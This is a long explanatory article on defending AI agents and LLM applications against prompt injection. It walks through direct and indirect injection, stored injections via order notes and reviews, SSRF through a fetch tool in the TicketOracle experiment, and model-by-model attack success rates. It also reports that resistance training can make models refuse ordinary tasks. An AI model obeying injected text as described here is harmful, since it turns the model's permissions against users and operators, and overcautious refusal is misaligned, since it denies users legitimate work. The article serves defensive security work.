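# Securing an AI system against untrusted input, from the model and its plugins to generated code and database writes

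## How untrusted text moves through an AI system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies usually build it into a larger application, which may also search the web, open files, look up customers in a database or run code. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as a set of software components, including the model, user interfaces, databases and modules that process input and output. Such a system has the weaknesses of ordinary software, as well as others that come from the model and from how developers connect it to the other components.

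Many of the added weaknesses involve untrusted input, meaning any text, file or message whose author is not entitled to direct the system. Examples include a web page, a customer's email and a record that a stranger saved last year. Most programs store or display such text without acting on its meaning. A language model responds to the meaning, so an attacker can write text that makes the model follow their instructions, which is called prompt injection. The harm depends on what the model's output can reach. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same string may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model can write to a database.

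### One turn of an agent

An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out, and the results go back to the model. For example, a shop's support assistant has two tools, which are functions that the model can call and the surrounding software runs. One looks up an order and the other issues a refund. A customer writes to ask where a parcel is.

The application first assembles a prompt, the text that it will send to the model. The prompt contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message and whatever the software has retrieved, such as a page of the returns policy. It also includes a list of tools, which the model reads as text, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, these entries go into the system message, the part of the prompt that normally holds the developer's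 own instructions.

The model then returns text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a short structured message that names the order lookup and gives an order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states: "The model never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code in the application reads the tool's name and inputs from the message, runs the lookup with the application's permissions and collects the result.

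To finish the turn, the application sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and the result. In Anthropic's format, the result is placed in a message with the user role. OpenAI says the result is typically a string, which the model interprets as needed. If the order record in the result includes a delivery note written by a third party, that note is now part of the prompt. The model may respond with the final answer or with another tool call, which repeats the cycle.

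After the model writes a tool call, the developer's code can refuse to run it. The form of a call is easy to check. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes calls conform to the declared list of inputs, so a refund tool that expects an order number and an amount will get both, but a refund to the wrong person also has the correct form. The developer doesn't always control whether a call runs. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches whose results go back into the model before the developer's application receives anything.

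### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The shop's instructions, the customer's question and the third party's delivery note are next to each other in that sequence. Developers can label each part, and the companies that train models can teach them to give some labels more weight. But the labels are also text in the prompt, and only training makes the model likely to follow them. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and predicts the next token from the text so far. An instruction in the delivery note can therefore change the model's prediction, just as an instruction from the shop can.

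Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Most business databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's web page asks for a customer's name and looks up the balance. If the programmer pastes the name straight into the text of the command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and the database will execute it. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard defence in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* is the parameterised query. The programmer fixes the whole command first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name separately. The database engine never treats the name as a command, so if a visitor types SQL into the box, the database just searches for a customer with that name.

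A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder. Willison (2022) wished for a model interface with separate slots for instructions and data in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the post that proposed the term "prompt injection". One version of OpenAI's GPT-3 already had both, but attacks placed in the data slot still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture of language models.

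Willison had called SQL injection the obvious parallel to prompt injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it may lead experienced web developers to expect an equally complete cure. The cause is much the same, since in each case a programmer joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. By David C's account, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed the industry towards safer defaults. No comparable default is available for prompts, so the remedy does not carry over.

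This argument applies to current models and does not rule out a future design that could enforce a boundary. David C likewise says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. How often a well-trained model will ignore an injected instruction has to be measured.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Riley Goodside gave the first widely noticed examples in September 2022. He showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a passage, would abandon the translation if the passage contained a contrary order, even when the developer's instructions warned of this trick. Willison named the attack prompt injection the next day. That week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to disclose its instructions and post threats. By then, Willison (2022) had admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt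 injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

*Ignore Previous Prompt*, a November 2022 workshop paper by Perez and Ribeiro, studied two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the task the developer set, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. Both are direct prompt injections, in which the attacker types to the model. Jailbreaking overlaps with direct prompt injection, but the word usually refers to getting a model to break its safety rules, whereas an injection may aim at something no safety rule forbids, such as sending a file to the wrong address.

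When attackers could reach only the model they were typing to, other people's data was mostly safe from them. Indirect prompt injection, introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023), removed this protection. The attacker's text arrives in content that the model reads on behalf of someone else, so the attacker needs no access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate hides an instruction to the model in their CV, and that instruction shapes the answer to the recruiter's question.

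Greshake and colleagues distinguished several routes by which an attacker's text can reach a model. In passive delivery, the attacker publishes text and waits for a search or retrieval system to pick it up. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for instance in an email that an assistant will process. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, and found that text invisible to the user could still steer the model. They also described cases in which a user unwittingly copies an attacker's text from a website and pastes it into a chat. This last route doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect prompt injection, because the user submits text that an attacker wrote. The text is still untrusted, since for security its authorship matters more than how it entered the system.

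Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The possible consequences they listed included data theft, fraud, false summaries and disruption of service. An email assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm. In a stored injection, an application copies the injected text into a memory or database, so the attack can outlast the conversation and take effect when a model later reads the text. The researchers' demonstrations on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4 showed that the attacks were feasible on the systems of early 2023, but not how common the attacks would become.

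### The confused deputy

An injected agent is harmful because it has powers the attacker lacks. This pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

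A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. A well-meaning hotel porter with a master key is in the same position when a guest asks for a suitcase from "my room" but gives another guest's room number.

Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could check for the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. He favoured "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write only through that. A user with no right to the billing file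 would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

The support assistant is a deputy of this kind. It acts for the customer, but it looks up orders and pays refunds with the shop's permissions. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the classical flaw can be repaired and this one cannot. Tymshare's programmers could work out which line of the compiler's code had requested the billing file, and for whom. A model's tool call depends on everything in the prompt at once, and so does any account the model gives of whom it was acting for. Keeping the customer's authority separate from the shop's therefore requires software outside the model.

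### Least privilege

The other classical idea, least privilege, restricts what a confused deputy can do by giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Computer scientists had set down this rule by 1975. Someone who comes in to water the plants, for example, gets the front-door key but not the combination to the safe. The rule limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it shortens the list of programs to examine when a permission has been misused.

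In an OWASP example, a web application's login page only needs to read the table of usernames and passwords, while its sign-up page must add rows to it. The database can enforce this difference only if the two pages connect through separate accounts. If they share an account, a flaw in the login page would let an attacker add users.

David C relays a rule of thumb for agents from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Nobody would give a random correspondent access to the company's payment system, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not have it either. Following the rule can sometimes make an agent less useful. A programmer knows what a login page needs when writing it, but a general assistant's needs depend on the next request, and people often want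 it to read a stranger's message and then do something about it.

### Where each component can fail

Five components recur in these systems, and each has a failure of its own.

- The model can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction, because it handles both as text to be continued.
- Tools and plugins (a plugin being a separately supplied package that adds tools or instructions) can bring an outside supplier's descriptions into the prompt, where they may influence the model before it has called anything.
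- Generated code can give an attacker the full range of a programming language, where a tool call offers only a fixed set of actions.
- The database can preserve a bad change or an injected sentence long after the conversation that produced it, and serve it to other users as an ordinary record.
- The runtime, meaning the servers, network and credentials on which the rest depends, can leak a key that works without the model's involvement.

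## Tracing each input to the places where it can do harm

The harm an injection can do depends on what the model's output can reach, so anyone securing an AI application needs a map of where outsiders' text enters, where text takes effect, and the routes between them.

In security engineering, a sink is a point where text takes effect, such as a code interpreter, a database engine, a web page or a network request. A taint-style vulnerability is a flaw that lets untrusted input reach a sensitive operation. Researchers have long studied such flaws in operating systems, web applications and firmware. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) treats the language model as a new source of untrusted input for sinks that software already had.

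A lecture at UT Austin applies the idea to agents by pairing sources that an attacker or an accident can affect, such as an email, a web page or a stale file, with sinks such as a shell, the network or a cloud service. The lecturer credits this framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A filter may miss a well-made fraudulent email because it looks like ordinary business, but developers can pair sources with sinks without guessing how an attack will be worded.

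### A repair firm's assistant

For example, a firm that repairs household appliances might use an AI agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and send replies. The agent also updates the order record when a customer moves house or wants a different appointment. Every Friday a manager asks for a report, such as one on late repairs by district, and the agent's model writes a short script that the firm's server runs on the order data.

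The developers built the first version in a hurry. They gave the assistant one database account that can read and change every order. They also run the report scripts on the same server as the rest of the application, with access to its files, its passwords and the internet. These choices cause no trouble in a demonstration with friendly customers.

### From entry points to a ranked list

The first step is to find the entry points by asking, for each piece of text that can end up in a prompt, who could have written it. Emails and their attachments are obvious entry points, but the order records are easier to miss because the firm owns the database. Customers typed some of the notes in those records into a booking form, and the assistant copied others from earlier emails, so the notes are untrusted input. Tool descriptions are also untrusted if an outside supplier wrote them.

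Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by what they control, which is a useful check on the list. Their categories include people who inject text directly or indirectly, attackers who tamper with plugins, and insiders with privileged access to logs and stored data. At the repair firm, the insider could be an employee who can edit order notes directly, or a thief using that employee's password. An attacker can also change position, for instance when an ordinary customer plants text that the system retrieves later.

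The next step is to list the sinks. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), a study of data flow in applications that call language models, the typical sinks in 22 vulnerable files were functions that execute code, send a query to a database or start an operating-system command. A developer who searches the firm's code for such functions will find the script interpreter and the database calls, but could easily miss the outgoing email and the web page where the manager reads the report, since neither looks like a command. Both are also sinks, because an email reply can carry data out of the firm and a browser may run code that someone has inserted into a page.

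The next step is to draw the paths from each input to the sinks, the places where it can do harm. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow a value from a web form through successive variables to a query. An analyst can't follow text through a language model this way, because the model's output need not share a single word with the email that caused it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* asked four recent models to judge whether attacker-controlled content could pass through a model's response to a given sink. They were given the source code, the prompt template and the response. GPT-5.5 scored between 39% and 69% on the three measures in the results.

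Given how hard the question is, it is prudent to assume that anything in a prompt can influence anything in the output. The map therefore has a line from every input that enters a prompt to every sink that the model's response can reach. Some of those lines will never carry an attack, but leaving out a line that could carry one is a worse mistake than including one that never will. A developer can remove a line by changing the software. For example, if the report script came from a separate model call that received only the manager's request and the names of the database columns, customers' emails would have no direct path to the interpreter.

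Paths can also run through storage. A customer's email arrives on Monday, the assistant copies a sentence from it into the order notes, and on Friday the model reads those notes while preparing the report. A stored injection follows this route, which a diagram of a single conversation would not show. So the map needs a line from each sink that saves text back to the list of inputs. It should also include routes that bypass the model, such as one through a flaw in the booking form.

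A reviewer should record what the software can do at each sink, which is often more than the task requires. The lookup tool is meant to find the order of the customer who wrote in, but it will return any order if given the right number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in its account of the OWASP list, attributes damaging actions by a model mainly to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. For each tool, the reviewer can therefore record the operations it offers, the data it can touch, and whether it acts before a person has looked. The actual settings of the database account are better evidence of a tool's permissions than the design document.

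The last step is to rank the inputs, first by the worst action that the permissions allow, and then by how many people can write the input, whether the firm can undo the damage, and whether anyone would notice in time. The attacks that the model seems most likely to fall for are a poor starting point, because that likelihood can change when the developer changes the model. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tried the same attacks on one test application with seven models, and some that always worked with one model never worked with another. This order is consistent with OWASP's advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what its output can reach.

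The table gives the result for the repair firm's first version.

| Rank | Untrusted input | Sink | Permission held there | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order notes, including text copied from emails | Interpreter that runs the report script | The server's files, passwords and internet connection | Theft of all customer data, or control of the server |
| 2 | Emails and attachments | Order update | Write access to every field of every order | False addresses and appointments, possibly in bulk |
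| 3 | Emails and attachments | Order lookup, followed by a reply | Read access to every order, and freedom to email anyone | Disclosure of other customers' details |
| 4 | Emails and attachments | Notes field of an order | Write access to text that later prompts will include | A stored injection that reaches the Friday report |
| 5 | Order notes | Report page in the manager's browser | The manager's logged-in session | Hostile code acting with the manager's access |

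The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement. A firm with good backups might reasonably put disclosure second, because it can restore altered records in an afternoon but can't recall an address once a stranger has it. The fourth row ranks low as a harm in itself, but it is the first half of the path in the top row, so a control on what the assistant writes into the notes would reduce both risks.

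### Published flaws that need a model

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) checked how many published flaws in AI software follow such paths. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as a software flaw that an attacker can exploit only through a language model's output or decisions.

The study started with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people who report flaws in AI software. Three public vulnerability databases listed 2,888 distinct flaws in these components. Five researchers labelled the flaws independently, reconstructing the route from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation, and settled disagreements by discussion. They excluded a flaw from the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was weak.

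Of the 2,888 flaws the researchers reviewed, only 41 needed a model in the exploit. Another 75 were ordinary flaws in AI software, and these 116 flaws make up the LiLCVE dataset. The researchers judged the other 2,772 unrelated to language models. In an earlier collection of 1,229 flaws in the LLM supply chain, only 11 needed a model in the exploit.

The researchers distinguished ordinary software flaws from those that depend on the model's output. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library, a crafted model file could run an attacker's code while the program loaded it. This is an ordinary flaw because the attack worked without any output from the model. An attack on Langroid, a framework for building agents, depended on the model's output because the attacker had to induce the agent to write a malicious expression, which the surrounding software then evaluated.

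Of the 41 cases, 20 involve generated code or expressions that the software runs. Seven involve generated database queries, and another seven involve tool actions, in which the model chooses a tool or fills in its inputs. In four cases, an application displays the model's output unsafely. The remaining three involve code that parses the output or passes it to another function. The repair firm has a sink for each of the first four categories, and for the fifth if its software has to extract tool calls from the model's text.

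The 75 ordinary flaws resemble those in any other software. Typical ones let an attacker read or write files outside a permitted folder, forge network requests or exhaust a server's resources. In Open WebUI, a chat interface, an attacker could write files through ordinary inputs without involving a model. A team that watches only the prompts would miss these flaws, so updating the surrounding software matters too.

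Of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 51.2% are rated critical, the top band of the usual severity scale. Ma and colleagues give conflicting figures for how far this exceeds the share in other software. In the abstract, the share is 15.5% higher than for ordinary flaws in AI software and 30.3% higher than for conventional software. In the body, the gaps are 28.8% and 35.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both sets of figures show that critical ratings are more common among LLM-in-the-loop flaws, but neither is a reliable measure of the gap.

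The sample is also small. The 51.2% is 21 of 41 flaws, and if those 41 were a random sample of all such flaws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The dataset has four rendering flaws and three parsing flaws, which are too few to show which category is more common.

They were not a random sample either. Huntr lists open-source projects, so the assistants that companies build for themselves are mostly absent. Reward hunters have reason to look for severe flaws, and running an attacker's code is about as severe as a flaw can be. This may help explain both the high ratings and the size of the generated-code category. A public database also records a flaw only after someone has found and reported it. If an email caused the repair firm's assistant to change an address wrongly, the firm might correct the record without reporting the flaw.

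The figure of 41 in 2,888 reflects the choice of components more than the danger of connecting a model to a database, because many huntr components are general machine learning tools that never call a language model. The dataset is better evidence of which kinds of path exist than of how often they occur. It shows that published, widely shared software has contained all five kinds, and that the generated-code path is worth checking early.

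### Classical web flaws reached through a model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian worked from the other direction, starting with well-known flaws in web applications and asking how an attacker might reach each one through a model. In most of these "LLM-mediated web attacks", the attacker influences the model's output, which then reaches a component with a familiar weakness.

For five of the eight classes, they could point to earlier research or public reports:

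- SQL injection happens here when a visitor asks a chatbot for data in plain language, the model writes the query, and the application runs it with database permissions that the visitor lacks.
- Cross-site scripting makes a web page run an attacker's code in a user's browser. In a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat site, the model produced the code and the page ran it with access to the user's session.
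- Template injection exploits the software that fills in page templates, by getting it to treat text as commands. One agent application passed the model's reply straight into such software.
- Command injection turns outside text into part of an operating-system command. Snyk Labs, a security research group, showed that text in a code repository could steer a coding assistant into a harmful call to a flawed MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.
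- Insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, means fetching a record by its number without checking that the requester may see it. A customer-service chatbot gave out other people's email and delivery addresses to someone who supplied their order numbers, which followed a predictable pattern.

The last case is nearly the same as the third row of the repair firm's table. The evidence for it is an online article by the person who found the flaw, while the SQL case comes from a conference paper. For all five cases, "documented" means that someone has described how the exploit works, which doesn't establish how often criminals use it.

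The paper constructs the other three classes by analogy. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to contact an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. This attack worked with several models in the paper's test application, which was deliberately built without address checks. In the hypothetical XML example, an assistant writes structured files for an older system, and an unsafe parser follows a reference in one of them and fetches something private.

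The third constructed class is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. In the paper's scenario, the request adds a false payment address to an assistant's memory, and the model retrieves it in a later, unrelated conversation. The attack doesn't require prompt injection, because a false fact in memory can do the damage without containing any instruction. The paper cites reporting on AI browsers as an example but still classes the scenario as constructed.

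Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually doesn't create the weakness. The chatbot with the order numbers supports them, because a web form with the same missing check would have leaked the same addresses. Ma and colleagues put more weight on what is new, and generated queries are a good example. When a model writes the whole SQL command, the programmer can't set it in advance, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian accept that parameterised queries are then insufficient. Both positions lead to a check at the sink, but the traditional check is enough only for some sinks.

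Their scheme leaves out code injection because they don't count it as a traditional web flaw. A team that checked only the scheme's eight classes could overlook the repair firm's report script, even though generated code is the largest category in LiLCVE.

### Matching the paths to the OWASP lists

Many security teams organise their reviews around OWASP's lists. OWASP (2025) released its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications the following August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the new edition by the security company Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools and memory. The repair firm's assistant fits both descriptions, so both lists apply to it.

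SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency at the top of the LLM list. Last is improper output handling, which means passing on a model's output without adequate checks. Giskard (2025) sets out the agentic list, which has separate entries for tool misuse, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning. The paths in the two research schemes fit these entries roughly as follows.

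| What the model's output becomes | LiLCVE category | Class of web attack | Closest entry for LLM applications | Closest entry for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or expressions | Generated code | Template injection | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
| A database query | Generated queries | SQL injection | Improper output handling | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| A tool call | Tool actions | Command injection, IDOR, server-side request forgery | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation; identity and privilege abuse |
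| Part of a web page | Rendering | Cross-site scripting | Improper output handling | No close match |
| Structured data for other code | Parsing | XML external entities | Improper output handling | No close match |

The table has no row for memory poisoning because the research schemes treat it differently. The constructed forgery attack writes to memory before the model acts, and LiLCVE has no separate category for memory. Invicti notes that the prompt injection entry now covers injections that persist in memory, and the agentic list includes memory and context poisoning as a separate risk.

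A team should be careful about basing its priorities on OWASP's rankings. For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten based on the incidents alone.

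OWASP explains the low count by saying that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is possible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom succeeded for other reasons, or if few victims reported attacks. Record-keeping may also contribute. Databases tend to file a flaw under the weakness that a developer can patch, so a prompt injection that ended in a code interpreter could be recorded as code injection. About two-thirds of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws in LiLCVE are labeled as traditional injection or execution weaknesses.

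OWASP moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth, the last on its list, even as it widened the category's scope. Invicti attributes the drop to the greater urgency of other risks on the list. Yet 34 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws, all but the tool actions, fit this category. OWASP has to rank code execution against misinformation and runaway computing bills, across applications that may not run code at all. The repair firm's application does run code, and its most dangerous path, from a customer's note to a script on the server, falls in this category.

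## What the model and its instructions can and cannot stop

In the repair firm's application, the worst attack path begins when the model follows an instruction in a customer's note. A developer can try to stop the attack there, before it reaches a script or a database. The usual controls are a model that resists injected instructions, extra training, restrictions in the system prompt, and a guard model, which is a second model that checks text for attacks before the application uses it. Switching models or adding a paragraph to a prompt may take an afternoon, far less time than redesigning an application, so developers may be tempted to rely on these controls alone.

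### The TicketOracle experiment

In April 2026 Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested two of these controls, the choice of model and the written restriction. They built TicketOracle, a small web application with concert listings, ticket prices and visitors' reviews. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches the text at a web address and returns it to the model. The same machine runs an administrative service that can list users' personal details and delete accounts. It accepts connections only from the machine itself, so an outsider can't reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can. Nothing checks the addresses the tool is given, so only the model's refusal to fetch them could protect the service.

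In four scenarios the attacker types into the chat. The attacker tests whether a program on the machine is listening for connections (the port probe), asks for users' details (the data leak), or deletes a user or an event (the unauthorised change). In the fourth, the blind request, the attacker also changes something, but through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth scenario, a stored injection, the attacker posts a concert review containing instructions, and an innocent user later asks the assistant about that concert.

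The researchers ran ten trials for each model and scenario. They counted a blind request as successful if it appeared in the server's log. For every other attack, the assistant had to fetch the address and repeat the resulting data to the user, so the count could miss a deletion that the assistant carried out without mentioning it. The table shows successful attacks out of ten. All four direct attacks were against the plain prompt, and the last column is for a prompt with a written restriction.

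| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Unauthorised change | Blind request | Stored, plain prompt | Stored, restricted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
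| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same flawed application, Llama complied in all 40 direct trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 complied in none. The ranking of the other models depended on the attack. GPT-oss never leaked the user list but made the unauthorised change every time. Nearly every direct attack worked on Qwen and DeepSeek, but the stored attack never did. The stored attack worked on GPT-oss half the time. Testing only through the chat would have ranked GPT-oss well above Qwen, and that ranking could be wrong for an application that mostly reads strangers' text.

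### What ten trials can establish

If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.26, so ten failed attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only true success rates above roughly 26%. A model that an attacker could hijack one time in five would still resist every attempt in about one out of nine ten-attempt tests.

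The calculation assumes independent trials, but each set of ten took place in one conversation, so the model could see the earlier attempts and its own replies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's refusals grew shorter and firmer as the attack was repeated, until they were close to single words. Refusing once probably makes the model more likely to refuse again, and complying once may likewise make it more likely to comply again. In the worst case, we learn little more from ten trials than from one. Someone who attacks the repair firm by email may start a new conversation with each message, so a test for that firm should start a new conversation for each trial.

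### Restrictions written into the prompt

To harden TicketOracle, the researchers added a list of permitted addresses and event names to the system prompt and told the model to answer anything else with a fixed refusal. Every direct attack then failed on every model, including Llama. However, the researchers did not optimise their attack prompts against the models, so the result applies only to attackers who have not prepared for the restriction.

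The stored attack gave mixed results. With the hardened prompt, GPT-oss went from five failures to none, but Llama went from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the same hardening blocked the attack on one model and amplified it on the other. The evidence for amplification is weak because the attack changed along with the prompt. In the hardened test, the planted review contained extra text that posed as an official change to the list. Even if the trials had been independent, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as six and ten about 9% of the time. Changing one variable at a time would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the attack, and Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents a method of that kind from a study of 14 models. The TicketOracle result still counts against written restrictions, since Llama followed a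 stranger's review over the developer's explicit rule in all ten trials.

In the paper's set-up, the allow-list was text in the system prompt, and no code compared the requested address with it. This contradicts the paper's claim elsewhere that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model can reason about them. The model read the list and then read a review that contradicted it. If the application had checked each tool call against a list in its own code, the review could not have changed the outcome. A network rule blocking the assistant from the administrative service would also have stopped the requests. When a supplier says a product has an allow-list, the buyer should ask which program enforces it.

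Written restrictions are still useful for preventing mistakes. The repair firm might instruct its assistant to look up only the orders of the customer who wrote in, which would help when a customer mistypes an order number. The instruction is much weaker against someone who lies about who they are, because the model can identify the sender only from the email itself. If the firm logs each lookup with the sender's verified address, it can measure how often the instruction fails by counting lookups of other customers' orders.

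### What the published resistance figures measure

Some developers publish much larger tests in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a new model. The table gives figures for several of Anthropic's 2026 models, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) and The Decoder.

| Model | Setting | Attacker or test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
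| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
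| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both resisted every attack in TicketOracle. But when Opus 4.6 worked from what was on the screen in a graphical interface, single attack attempts succeeded more than one time in six. A model's resistance therefore depends on the application around it, and its attack success rate in coding is a poor guide to its rate in an assistant that reads web pages or email.

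The graphical-interface figures also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would reach about 79%, but the attacker needed 200. The attack probably succeeded almost at once on some of the tested tasks and failed through all 200 attempts on others. An average over such a mixture is a poor guide to any one application, which may resemble the easy tasks or the hard ones.

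An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does, and this adaptation matters more than the number of attempts. If a model stops every attack on a fixed list, that may only mean the list is old. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for injections that work. On one benchmark, every prewritten attack failed against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, while the trained attacker succeeded 95% of the time.

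No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will meet, the true success rate would be below about 2.3% at 95% confidence, but real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own application around the model may not have the same protections.

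The most capable model is not always the most resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5, but Opus 5 did better on Gray Swan's test, at 2.0% against 2.8%. Newer models aren't always safer either. In its June card, Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, ranked between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests, although Anthropic also reported that it had the best result to date on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a separate section on prompt injection in agents in that model's card. A team adopting Fable 5.2 should use the figures from that section instead of the older ones.

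The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. If its claim is right, the model's clean results on other benchmarks may partly reflect how easy those benchmarks are.

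### Training a model to resist

Developers who can modify their model can train it to resist injections. In adversarial training, they collect attacks that work, plant them in practice tasks and adjust the model until it completes the user's task anyway. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the steps it took when the same task contained no attack. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and gets a reward only if it finishes the user's job without doing the attacker's.

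A model can simply decline when a user asks for something harmful, but refusal is not a good enough response to an indirect injection. The user's request is legitimate, and the model usually needs the rest of the contaminated page or email to fulfil it. Training a model to resist injections can make it complete fewer legitimate tasks. Before such training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of tasks that contained no attack. After fine-tuning it completed about 16%, and after reinforcement learning between 26% and 30%, depending on the training attacks. The losses were smaller for Qwen3-4B, another small model. He and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model may learn to give up whenever harmless text is phrased as an order.

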